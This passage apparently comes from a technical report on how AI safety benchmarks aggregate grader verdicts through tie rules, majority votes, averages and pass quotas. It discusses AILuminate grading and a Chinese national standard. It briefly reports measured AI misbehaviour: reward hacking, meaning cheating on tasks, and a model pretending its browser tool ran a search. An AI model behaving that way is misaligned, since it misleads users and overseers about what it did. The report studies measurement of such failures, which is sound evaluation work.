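The frequency of ties depends on the number of graders, the number of labels and the difficulty of the material. A large odd panel with few labels is close to a best case. Kohli's nine models chose among three labels and tied on 11 of 1,000 items (1.1%) in one dataset and 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) in another. Four of the 11 ties in the first dataset were 3–3–3 splits, and all the others were 4–4–1. The tasks with only two labels had no ties because all nine models voted.

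Even so few ties can affect a close comparison. On the first dataset, the panel beat the best single model by two items and the hash broke 11 ties, so a different tie rule could have put the single model ahead.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tests the safety of models that take in sound and images. Five AI models voted on three yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it showed that the tested model had understood the request, whether it was harmful, and whether it was a refusal. The votes split 4–1 on 19.3% of responses for understanding, 22.6% for harm, and 20.7% for refusal. Most votes were either 4–1 or unanimous. On a sample of 500, the majority vote matched the consensus of three human annotators in 92.2% of cases.

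When five graders vote, losing one vote to a technical fault can cause a tie only if the vote was 3–2. A 4–1 vote becomes either 3–1 or 4–0. If the missing vote is random, a 3–2 vote becomes 2–2 in three cases out of five. Most verdicts are therefore safe from a single fault.

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to check whether answers about office documents contained particular facts. When they removed one judge, the remaining two reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the facts, depending on which judge they removed. A third judge cannot outvote two who agree, so the mismatches can occur only where the remaining two disagree. The two-judge panels must therefore have split on at least 11% to 22% of the facts.

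Most of these disagreements involved Gemini, which graded more strictly than the other two judges. In a pair that includes Gemini, a tie will usually mean that Gemini failed the answer and the other judge passed it. Counting ties as "fail" therefore usually means accepting Gemini's verdict over the other judge's, and counting them as "pass" usually means the reverse.

The graders in Han and Takahashi's study disagreed far more. All three gave the same label on only 22.4% of 275,966 responses, whereas three fair coins would all land the same way 25% of the time. The three pairs of graders agreed on 53.5%, 49.0% and 36.2% of responses. The total includes multiple-choice questions, on which the graders were unanimous more often than on open-ended questions about safety and hacking, so agreement on the safety questions was probably lower than these figures.

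The same figures imply that the panel needed its tie rule on 6.1% of responses, about 17,000, because no two graders agreed. This assumes that all the rates cover the same responses. A response has three agreeing pairs of graders if all three labels match, one if only two match, and none if all three differ. The three pairwise agreement rates add up to 138.7%. Unanimous responses contribute 3 × 22.4% = 67.2%, which leaves 71.5% of responses with exactly one agreeing pair and 6.1% with none. Without the Llama grader, the other two would disagree on 64% of responses.

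Tie rates here differ greatly from those on the office benchmark, probably in part because the graders differ. Shaik and colleagues used three of the strongest models available at the time to check narrow factual claims that experts had written for the purpose. Han and Takahashi used much smaller models, partly on open-ended responses where the line between helping and refusing is often unclear. Tie rates from one design don't reliably predict those from another, so testers need to count ties on their own outputs.

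### How far one tie rule can move the unsafe rate

The effect of a tie rule on a single round of panel votes has a simple upper limit. Let s be the share of outputs that have more "unsafe" votes than "safe" votes, and let t be the share that are tied. If ties count as safe, the unsafe rate is s. If they count as unsafe, it is s + t. Any other rule sends some fraction k of the ties to "unsafe" and gives

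s + kt,

where k lies between 0 and 1. With a casting vote, k depends on the chosen grader's habits. The tie rule can therefore move the unsafe rate by at most t, the share of tied outputs. (Leaving tied outputs out gives s/(1 − t), which lies in the same range.)

The groups of four in the earlier example reach this limit. At an unsafe rate of 40%, the two tie rules gave results 34.6 points apart, which is the probability of a 2–2 split.

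For Kohli's nine graders, the limit would be about one percentage point. For a panel like Han and Takahashi's it would be about six points, and for a pair of judges like those in the office benchmark it could be 22 or more. A one-point shift matters more when the unsafe rate is low. It changes little if a majority finds 40% of a model's outputs unsafe, but if a majority finds 0.5% unsafe and another 1.1% are tied, the tie rule determines whether the reported rate is 0.5% or 1.6%. The rule can also determine whether a model passes or fails when its rate is close to a fixed threshold.

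Grading more outputs does not solve this, because random sampling error shrinks but the share of tied outputs stays about the same. For a model with a 5% unsafe rate, sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 outputs and 0.07 with 100,000, so in a large test the tie rule can easily matter more than chance.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to the tie-breaking rule, provided every tie goes to the same label. Switching from "ties to safe" to "ties to unsafe" raises each model's unsafe rate by its share of ties, so the gap between two models changes only by the difference between those shares. That change can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a majority of graders rate 8% of model A's outputs unsafe and tie on 2%, while for model B they rate 6% unsafe and tie on 5%. If ties count as safe, A has the higher unsafe rate, at 8% against B's 6%. If ties count as unsafe,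 B has the higher rate, at 11% against A's 10%.

Models that fail on different subjects may well differ in how often graders tie on their outputs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared AI graders' verdicts on six safety criteria and found that they disagree more about some things than others. If a model's doubtful outputs concern a subject graders often disagree about, it will have more ties, and its unsafe rate will depend more on the rule for settling them.

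The limit of t applies when the tester counts the panel verdicts after one round. If those verdicts become votes in another round, that round can also produce ties. The gap between the tie rules can then exceed t, as it did in the earlier example with 64 outputs.

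## How do published safety benchmarks turn single outputs into one grade?

In AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, panels vote on individual responses. Every later step combines those verdicts by counting and division, without another round of voting.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that publishes AI benchmarks, tests chatbots with AILuminate. The benchmark sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Each prompt is a single message from a malicious or vulnerable user. A response that breaks the benchmark's rules is labelled "violating", which this report calls unsafe. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how these responses become one of five grades.

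### Where people and graders vote

Some of AILuminate's AI graders were trained on responses labelled by people. Three raters marked each response as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided the label. Three votes on two labels cannot tie, but the raters' guidelines contain something close to a tie rule. Raters should assume benign intent, which in practice means marking truly ambiguous content as safe, and should ask for further review if they cannot decide. If all three raters mark an ambiguous response as safe, the unanimous vote makes it look like a clear case.

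Raters split fairly often in an earlier trial version of the benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that three trained annotators labeled 1,320 responses. All three agreed on 1,127 and split 2–1 on the other 193, or 14.6%. If each response had lost one of its three votes at random, about 10% would have ended in a tie. An AI grader had flagged half of this sample but only 4.8% of all responses, so these rates may not hold for a typical set.

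In version 1.0, several AI graders judge each response together. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons tuned for the purpose, and others are general-purpose models with special instructions. Each grader gives "unsafe" a probability p, and MLCommons measures how uncertain the grader is by its entropy,

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for a grader that is split 50–50 between "safe" and "unsafe", 0.97 at 60–40 and 0.29 at 95–5. Before any votes are counted, MLCommons adjusts each grader's verdicts with a tunable threshold on H. Changing the threshold makes false-safe errors rarer and false-unsafe errors more common, or the reverse. For example, a tester could accept "safe" only if H is below 0.5, which requires the grader to give "safe" a probability above about 89%. A grader that gives "safe" a probability of 60% would then return "unsafe", so the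 threshold settles near-ties within a single grader.

MLCommons keeps the exact grader models and the rule for combining their verdicts confidential, because a developer who had them could filter a chatbot's responses through the same graders and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the panel can tie. Ghosh and colleagues say the rule was chosen for the lowest rate of false-safe verdicts and the most repeatable results. A designer with those priorities would presumably count ties as unsafe, or set the quota for an unsafe verdict even lower. The high false-unsafe rate that Ghosh and colleagues report fits this guess, but the thresholds could also have caused it.

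### From percentages to five grades

Once each response has a label, MLCommons calculates the tested system's score S, the percentage of its responses that are unsafe:

S = (unsafe responses / all responses) × 100%.

It then divides S by the score R of a reference system. The ratio S/R determines every grade except the highest.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S/R is at most 0.5 |
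| Good | S/R is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S/R is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S/R is 3 or more |

MLCommons sets R by taking the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters and using the worse of their scores. At least two such systems therefore always earn a grade of Good or better. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately in the same way, with its own R.

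The grades allow more unsafe responses than their names suggest. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* sets the threshold for Poor at 33.3% unsafe responses for hate and 73.2% for indiscriminate weapons. Dividing by 3 gives reference rates of 11% and 24%, and the rates for the other ten hazards fall in between. A system can therefore be Very Good on weapons with 12.2% of its responses graded unsafe. The true share is probably lower because the graders readily call responses unsafe. The prompts are also much more hostile than those in ordinary use.

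Ghosh and colleagues want a single top-level grade so that people without technical training can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system. The benchmark only provides the grade. Someone who decides to release only systems graded Very Good or better is choosing a quota on the percentage of unsafe responses relative to the reference, and no vote takes place.

### Why the hazard grades do not vote

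Vidgen and colleagues came closer to a second round of voting. Version 0.5 graded a system on each of seven hazards, using a five-point scale from low to high risk, and they had to combine those grades into one. One option was to take the most frequent grade, which would have been a plurality vote among the hazards. It would have needed its own tie rule, because seven grades can split 3–3–1. They chose the worst grade instead, to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety.

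Version 1.0 dropped this step and calculates the overall grade directly from all the responses to all the prompts, not from the hazard grades. Since every hazard has 1,000 prompts, the overall score is the plain average of the 12 hazard scores.

These rules can disagree about the same responses. Suppose the reference system scores 18% on every hazard, and a tested system scores 10% on seven hazards and 60% on the other five. Its ratio is 0.56 on the seven, which is Good, and 3.3 on the five, which is Poor. The most frequent grade is Good and the lowest is Poor. All the responses together average 30.8%, a ratio of 1.7, so AILuminate's method gives Fair. A vote among the hazard grades would ignore the size of the five failures, much as reducing a batch of outputs to one verdict loses the margin of the vote.

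If version 0.5 had pooled all its prompts into one score, hate would have made up 63% of it, because 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts concerned hate. Version 1.0 prevents this by using equal numbers of prompts for each hazard, so its overall score depends on those numbers as well as on the formula.

Keeping the percentage also preserves differences that repeated voting would erase. If a tester ran the reference responses through many levels of voting in groups of four, with ties counted as unsafe, the tipping point would be 23%. Hate at 11% and violent crimes at 22% would both end as "safe", while weapons at 24% would end as "unsafe". AILuminate reports all three as percentages, so the gap between 22% and 24% stays small.

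### What has changed since version 1.0

In the trial version, 0.5, the second-worst grade covered 2 to 4 times the reference rate, and the worst grade began at 4 times. Version 1.0 lowered the threshold for the worst grade, so a system at 3.5 times the reference rate went from the second-worst grade to the worst without any change in its responses.

MLCommons still listed the same five bands in June 2026, after adding French in version 1.1 (MLCommons, 2025). A newer benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, uses the same graders and grading logic.

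Reference rates vary between languages. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* sets limits that imply reference rates from 10% for hate to 30% for weapons. A system with 8% unsafe responses on intellectual property would be graded Very Good in English, where the limit for that grade is 9.1%, but only Good in French, where it is 5.8%.

Systems can even swap ranks between the English and French editions of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Gemma 2 9b is graded Very Good in English and Good in French, while Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation is graded Good in English and Very Good in French. The grades alone do not show how much of this comes from the systems' behaviour and how much from a different reference.

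MLCommons (2026) has also announced an AILuminate Risk Label as part of a planned assurance programme. If the label draws on several grades, its designers will face the same choice as Vidgen and colleagues, and a majority or plurality vote would make ties possible again.

### What a tie rule does to the ratio

Suppose the panel of graders can tie, and that ties make up t percentage points of the responses for both the tested system and the reference. If ties count as safe, the ratio is S/R. If they count as unsafe, it is (S + t)/(R + t). The difference is

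(S + t)/(R + t) − S/R = (1 − S/R) × t/(R + t).

The ratio therefore moves a fraction t/(R + t) of the way to 1. Counting ties as unsafe makes a system that is safer than the reference look worse, as expected, but it also makes a less safe system look better, so both get closer to Good. With t = 1.5 points, the results are as follows.

| S | R | Ratio, ties to safe | Ratio, ties to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
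| 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 (Very Good) | 0.57 (Good) |
| 7% | 2% | 3.5 (Poor) | 2.4 (Fair) |
| 4.5% | 18% | 0.25 (Very Good) | 0.31 (Very Good) |
| 63% | 18% | 3.5 (Poor) | 3.3 (Poor) |

MLCommons' published limits imply reference rates far above 2%. At 18%, which is closer to those rates, the ratio moves only 8% of the way to 1, compared with 43% at 2%. A Very Good system falls to Good only if t is larger than R − 2S, which in the table is 1 point when R is 2% and 9 points when R is 18%. A tie rule is therefore unlikely to change many current grades, except those close to a limit.

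A tie rule that hardly matters now could decide grades later. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to become safer over time, which they see as a way of raising standards. As it does, R falls, and the same share of ties changes the ratio more.

It is also an assumption that the system and the reference have equal shares of ties. If ties occur in proportion to unsafe responses, counting them as unsafe multiplies S and R by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio can also move away from 1, or past it, when one system has many more ties than the other. A system with S = 8% against a reference of 18% has a ratio of 0.44, which is graded Very Good. If graders tie on 4% of its responses because it often gives half an answer, and on 1% of the reference's, counting ties as unsafe raises the ratio to 12/19 = 0.63 and lowers the grade to Good.

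### Grader error pulls in the same direction

Ordinary grading mistakes affect the ratio similarly, and probably by more. Ghosh and colleagues name grader error as the largest source of error they have observed, and its error band can span several grades. They argue that it affects grades much less than scores, because the reference system's score has the same bias.

The argument is only partly right. Let f be the false-unsafe rate and m the false-safe rate. A system whose true unsafe rate is S then gets a measured rate of

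S(1 − m) + (1 − S)f = f + S(1 − f − m).

The first term, f, is the same for every system, however safe it is. Suppose f is 10% and m is 5%, and the true unsafe rates are 2% for the tested system and 10% for the reference. The measured rates are then 11.7% and 18.5%, and their ratio is 0.63. The tested system gets only a Good, although its true unsafe rate is one-fifth of the reference's. Dividing by R stops the bias from making every system look bad, but it does not restore the true difference between the two systems.

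Version 0.5 had the opposite problem. Its only grader, the AI model LlamaGuard, flagged 4.8% of 560,170 responses. Vidgen and colleagues compared 660 flagged responses and 660 others with the majority judgment of their human annotators, who found 358 of the flagged responses and 88 of the others unsafe. If those shares held for the full set, about 15% of all responses would have been unsafe, three times the measured rate, and LlamaGuard would have missed most of the unsafe ones. This is a rough estimate because the sample deliberately covered all models and hazards evenly. No plausible tie rule would have an effect that large when a panel ties on one or two outputs in a hundred.

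### The absolute limit for Excellent

An Excellent grade depends on S alone, so the effect of the tie-breaking rule does not cancel out. The limit of 0.1% allows 12 unsafe responses out of 12,000. For a single hazard it allows one out of 1,000, so two tied responses are enough to lose the grade if ties count as unsafe. Kohli's panel of nine graders rarely tied, but it did so on 1.1% of the items in one dataset. At that rate, 132 of the 12,000 responses would be tied. This is eleven times the limit if ties count as unsafe, but those responses would not affect the grade if ties count as safe.

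Of the 15 systems in the English results of version 1.0, none is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also reports that no system in its test reached Excellent. MLCommons set the limit for Excellent beyond what current systems achieved, to encourage progress. But if the graders' false-unsafe rate is above 0.1%, even a flawless system would miss the top band, so until the graders improve, readers can infer little about a system from its failure to reach Excellent.

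### Averages of averages

A benchmark can combine verdicts in several levels without voting at any of them. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested 15 models that handle both text and images, using 6,802 scenarios. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) give each response a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is harmful, along with a severity rating from 0 to 3. The steps from there are:

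- average the three verdicts on each response, so that a 2–1 vote for "unsafe" counts as two thirds
- average the responses within each subcategory of harm
- average the results across the categories

This procedure doesn't need a tie rule. If one judge failed and the other two disagreed, the average would be one half, which would go up to the next level. Averaging also preserves margins. An unsafe rate of 40% stays at 40%, on average, at every level, whereas three levels of majority voting in groups of three would cut it to 20%.

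Levels still affect the score because they change how much each response counts. If one category has a single subcategory and another has three, and every subcategory has 100 responses, a response in the first category counts three times as much as one in the second. Lee and colleagues weight responses this way to stop large categories from dominating the score. The weights give some subjects more influence than others but don't bias the score toward either label, so swapping every verdict would turn a score of 30% into 70%.

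Lee and colleagues compared the judges' average severity ratings with those of three human annotators and found a correlation of 0.962. This is strong evidence that the judges rank responses much as people do, but weaker evidence for the percentages, since the correlation would be the same if the judges rated everything half a point too high. Lee and colleagues also report results by task type, and these differ widely. GPT-5 produced harmful output in 6.2% of text-to-text scenarios and 34.8% of those that asked it to combine several images.

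### Weighted means and separate scores

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines five evaluations. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, then takes a mean that gives refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

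The effect of a tie rule on an index of this kind would depend on its weights. Suppose several graders vote on whether each response is a refusal, they tie on t% of harmful requests and t% of harmless ones, and the index is an arithmetic mean with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests. Counting ties as refusals instead of answers raises the refusal rate on harmful requests by t points and lowers the answer rate on harmless requests by t points, so the index rises by 2t/3 − t/3 = t/3 points. With equal weights, the two changes would cancel.

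Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model a separate failure rate for each benchmark. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it lists 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a better result. The reward-hacking figure is a mean over 25 scenarios. Readers who want a single grade have to decide how much weight to give each benchmark.

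There is a good case for keeping benchmark scores separate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Averaging or taking a majority vote across benchmarks that measure the same trait would count that trait several times.

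AILuminate, UniSAFE, the Artificial Analysis index and Gray Swan's tracker all combine results across responses using rates or averages. None builds its rating from several levels of majority votes.

### Votes on the parts of a transcript

Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs (2026), does offer majority voting one step above the single verdict. It uses AI models as "scanners" that search transcripts, the records of what an AI agent wrote and did, for particular kinds of behaviour. A transcript can be longer than the scanner's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Since version 0.4.20, released on 16 March 2026, Scout can split such a transcript into segments, scan each one, and combine the results into one for the whole transcript. Testers can choose a built-in majority vote or have a language model combine the results.

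The segments form a batch, because each contains different events. The release note gives no tie rule for the majority reducer, and ties should be common, since the number of segments depends on transcript length and the scanner. Suppose an agent deletes a log file once in a transcript of 300,000 tokens, and the scanner makes no mistakes. The result still depends on how much the scanner reads at a time. A scanner that reads 100,000 tokens at a time produces three segments and a 2–1 majority for "safe". One that reads 150,000 produces two segments and a tie. One that reads the whole transcript at once returns "unsafe".

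A language model can combine the results without a fixed tie rule and can consider the content of each finding. Unlike a simple count, though, it may pass the wrong label to the next level.

Scout's scanners can also serve as graders in Inspect, so a tester could in principle use two levels of voting. Each scanner's verdict on a transcript would be the majority of its verdicts on the segments, and a panel of three scanners would then vote on the transcript. Suppose an ambiguous transcript has four segments, and each scanner independently flags each segment as unsafe 40% of the time. If a 2-2 tie counts as unsafe, one scanner flags the transcript 52% of the time and the panel flags it 54% of the time. If a tie counts as safe, one scanner flags it 18% of the time and the panel 8%. The second vote widens the gap between the tie rules from about 35 percentage points to 45, even though a panel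 of three cannot tie.

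## What does majority voting over outputs do to rare failures?

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are unsafe and a tester takes majority votes in batches of three, where ties can't occur. The probability of an "unsafe" verdict is 0.7% after one level and 0.016% after two. Using batches of four and counting ties as unsafe helps a little, but a 10% unsafe rate still falls to 5.2%, 1.5% and 0.14% over three levels because 10% is below the 23% tipping point.

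| Unsafe rate | Batches | After one level | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Threes | 0.7% | 0.016% | 0.000007% |
| 5% | Fours, ties to unsafe | 1.4% | 0.12% | 0.0008% |
| 10% | Threes | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.0016% |
| 10% | Fours, ties to unsafe | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| 10% | Fours, ties to safe | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0% |

Rare failures disappear because two seldom land in the same batch. In batches of three, one level of voting turns a small failure rate u into about 3u². Each further level squares the rate and triples the result, giving about (3u)^(2^N)/3 after N levels.

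When 5% of outputs are unsafe, about 75% of samples of 27 outputs contain at least one unsafe output. Majority voting in three levels of threes returns "unsafe" less than once in 13 million gradings. A single majority vote over all 27, which needs 14 unsafe outputs, does so even less often.

With many levels of batches of four, the tie rule determines the verdict only for models with unsafe rates between 23% and 77%. Few testers would knowingly release such a model for ordinary use. For a model with a 5% unsafe rate, the earlier test with 64 outputs returns "safe" more than 99.999% of the time under either tie rule.

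Tests with hostile prompts do reach that range. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, with and without documents to consult. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three AI graders flagged it. Averaged over models and conditions, the unsafe rate ran from 9.2% for questions about abuse to 26.4% for radiological weapons. At these average rates, a majority vote over outputs would call all 20 subcategories safe. Many levels of voting in groups of four, with ties counted as unsafe, would call only radiological weapons and explosives unsafe.

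### What a release decision needs to know

A majority vote over outputs shows whether most of them are unsafe, but someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know how often it fails, how badly, and in which circumstances.

OpenAI researchers estimate the first of these directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release.

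Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. With majority voting in batches of three, the predicted rate would produce an "unsafe" verdict about once in a billion batches, and the measured rate about once in 2.7 million. Almost every verdict would be "safe" at either rate, so nobody would notice that the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Because the researchers kept the rates, they could see the error and trace most of it to differences between the simulation and the real service.

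No way of combining verdicts can reveal a failure that is too rare to appear in the test. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates such risks by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

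Majority voting can hide even a common failure if it occurs mostly in one condition. Ministral-3-8B, one of the models in RAG-Safety-Bench, answered harmful questions correctly 90.7% of the time when one of its documents contained the answer. The figure was 26.0% with no documents, 18.8% with documents on the same topic, and 0.9% with unrelated ones. If a tester counts each correct answer as a failure, takes a majority within each condition, and then takes a majority of the four results, "safe" wins three to one, although the model almost always fails in one of the conditions.

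### "Unsafe if any output is unsafe"

Under the opposite rule, a single unsafe output fails the model. When outputs are grouped in pairs, this is the same as counting ties as unsafe, and a 10% unsafe rate grows to 19%, 34% and 57% over three levels. The grouping doesn't change the final result, so nobody can hide a failure by choosing the batches.

Under this rule, a single safe output wrongly graded unsafe makes a harmless model fail. If graders call 1% of safe outputs unsafe, and these errors are independent, a harmless model fails a test of 100 outputs 63% of the time and almost always fails a test of 1,000. To keep the risk at 5% with 1,000 outputs, the false-unsafe rate would have to be about one in 20,000.

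If three independent graders each wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs as unsafe, their majority wrongly flags 0.03%, and the harmless model fails the 100-output test 3% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, the beta-binomial model used earlier gives a wrong majority on 0.74% of safe outputs, and the harmless model fails 52% of the time.

The same problem affects experiments that look for very rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries to each of five small open models, 10,000 times per query. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful one. After 10,000 random samples per query, 74.0% had done so at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so repeated sampling separated two models that had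 looked equally safe. A majority vote over the answers to each query would presumably have classified nearly all the queries as safe.

With that many samples, however, a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries, even if the model never did anything harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge grader error as a limitation, but their results for another model, Olmo-3-7B, suggest that it explains only part of the rise. Olmo gave at least one flagged answer to only 17.9% of queries. If false alarms are equally likely for every model and query, the grader makes at most about two per 100,000 answers, which would account for no more than 18 of Llama's 74 points.

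Under an any-failure rule, shorter tests are also easier to pass. Even with perfect graders, a model with a 1% unsafe rate passes a test of 10 outputs 90% of the time and a test of 100 only 37% of the time. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, applies this kind of rule to some training data. Providers must check a sample from each batch of data that people have labelled to teach a model particular tasks, and discard the whole batch if the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" content. The rule sets no sample size, so a provider that checks fewer items will discard fewer batches.

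### Quotas between one output and half of them

With a quota between these extremes, a model can pass despite some false alarms, and can fail even if most of its outputs are safe. The table shows how often a model fails a test of 100 outputs if graders flag every unsafe output and 1% of safe ones.

| "Unsafe" verdicts needed to fail | Harmless model | 0.5% unsafe | 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 78% | 99.8% |
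| 2 | 26% | 44% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2% | 72% |
| 51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A quota of three separates the harmless model fairly well from the one with a 5% failure rate, but no quota does much to separate it from the one with a 0.5% failure rate, because the graders' false alarms are twice as common as that model's real failures. The tester needs better graders or many more outputs to tell those two models apart.

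The Chinese standard uses a quota for a model's outputs. The tester samples at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. With exactly 1,000 questions, a model passes with 100 unsafe answers and fails with 101. With perfect grading, its chance of passing falls gradually as its true unsafe rate rises, from 99% at a rate of 8% to 88% at 9%, 53% at 10%, 17% at 11% and 3% at 12%. Two models with true rates of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost equally likely to pass, yet one may be approved and the other rejected.

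Because the quota pools all 31 risks, it can also hide a failure confined to a few of them. The question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, but only 50 have to concern the promotion of terrorism or extremism. If a bank of 2,000 had 50 questions on each of three risks, a model could fail all 150 and lose only 7.5 percentage points. The pooled rate doesn't reflect severity either, since an answer that discloses a trade secret counts as much as one that promotes terrorism.

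A separate quota for each category prevents this, but gives a model more chances to fail by bad luck. Suppose a model fails the whole test if more than 5% of its outputs in any of 12 categories are unsafe, and its true unsafe rate is 4% in every category. With 100 outputs per category, it exceeds 5% in a given category 21% of the time and fails the test 94% of the time. With 1,000 per category, it still fails about 45% of the time. A majority vote over the categories would almost always pass this model, but like the earlier vote among hazard grades, it could also pass a model with serious failures in five of the 12.

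The Chinese standard also combines quotas with an any-failure rule. To meet its output requirements, a model must reach 90% in both a manual and an automated check, refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. A model that misses any one target fails. Neither level of this two-level hierarchy uses a majority.

Choosing the quota is a value judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares it to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and proposes that a public authority fix the acceptable rate in advance. A system would pass only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate, rather than the measured rate, stayed within the limit. For a 10% limit, 1,000 outputs and 95% confidence, the verdict would still change abruptly, but above 84 unsafe outputs instead of 100. A model whose true rate is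 exactly 10% would then pass less than 5% of the time. Some safer models would also fail, since one with a true rate of 8% would pass only about 70% of the time.

### When a panel outvotes the grader who is right

Majorities can also lose rare signals within a panel. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied this in fact-checking. Three AI judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) read a claim and the evidence about it. For 150 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, the correct label was "conflicting" because the evidence pointed both ways. Answering that the evidence supported or refuted the claim counted as an error.

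In the first version, the judges could answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Haiku alone chose a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims, and the panel's majority did so on 88.7%. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, or seven claims, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 8.0 points. On 100 claims from a second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, voting made no difference.

This is weak evidence against majorities. The judges had no "conflicting" label to choose, and Xu compared the panel with only one of its members. In about 71% of the AVeriTeC cases all three judges chose a side, so their shared tendency to do so was a bigger problem than dissenters being outvoted. The panel also did better than Haiku at the ordinary task of judging claims with one-sided evidence, getting 95% of 100 claims right compared with Haiku's 84%.

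When Xu added the "conflicting" label, the panel's errors on the 150 claims fell to 28. Of the 27 errors with complete votes, 14 were unanimous. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to choose a side. With so few cases, the true share of errors with an outvoted judge could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 66%.

Xu also tried a veto, letting a single vote for "conflicting" prevent the panel from choosing a side. The veto removed 13 of the 28 errors, so nearly all the lone dissenters must have chosen the correct label. But it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%. Xu's sample contains far more conflicting claims than the original dataset, whose development set has 38 of them and 427 one-sided ones. At those proportions, the veto would prevent about three errors and cause about 47. A safety tester might accept a similar veto if a missed failure did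 much more harm than a false alarm.

What counts as correct is also uncertain here. Xu had two people review 20 of the claims, and there was no claim where both thought the conflict should stand.

A larger panel gives clearer evidence that a majority can be the wrong quota. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI models on checking feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most models recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. The panel accepted feedback only if at least eight models called it valid, so a 7–7 tie counted as invalid. Even so, it caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models called it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

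If three independent graders each catch 30% of unsafe outputs, a majority vote catches 21.6%, while flagging every output that at least one grader marks unsafe catches 65.7%. If each grader also wrongly marks 1% of safe outputs as unsafe, the one-vote rule flags 3% of safe outputs, compared with 0.03% for the majority vote.

A majority vote helps most when one grader has a weakness that the others don't share. ShieldGemma, one of the three graders in RAG-Safety-Bench, calls a response unsafe if it breaks any of four policies, none of which is specifically about fraud. It flagged 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, while the other two graders flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. The majority flagged 13.0%, so ShieldGemma's weakness had little effect. A majority can also overrule a grader that is too strict. On questions about chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of responses, the other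 two graders flagged 15.8% and 19.0%, and the majority flagged 21.5%. We can't tell from these figures alone whether ShieldGemma was too strict or the other two missed unsafe responses.

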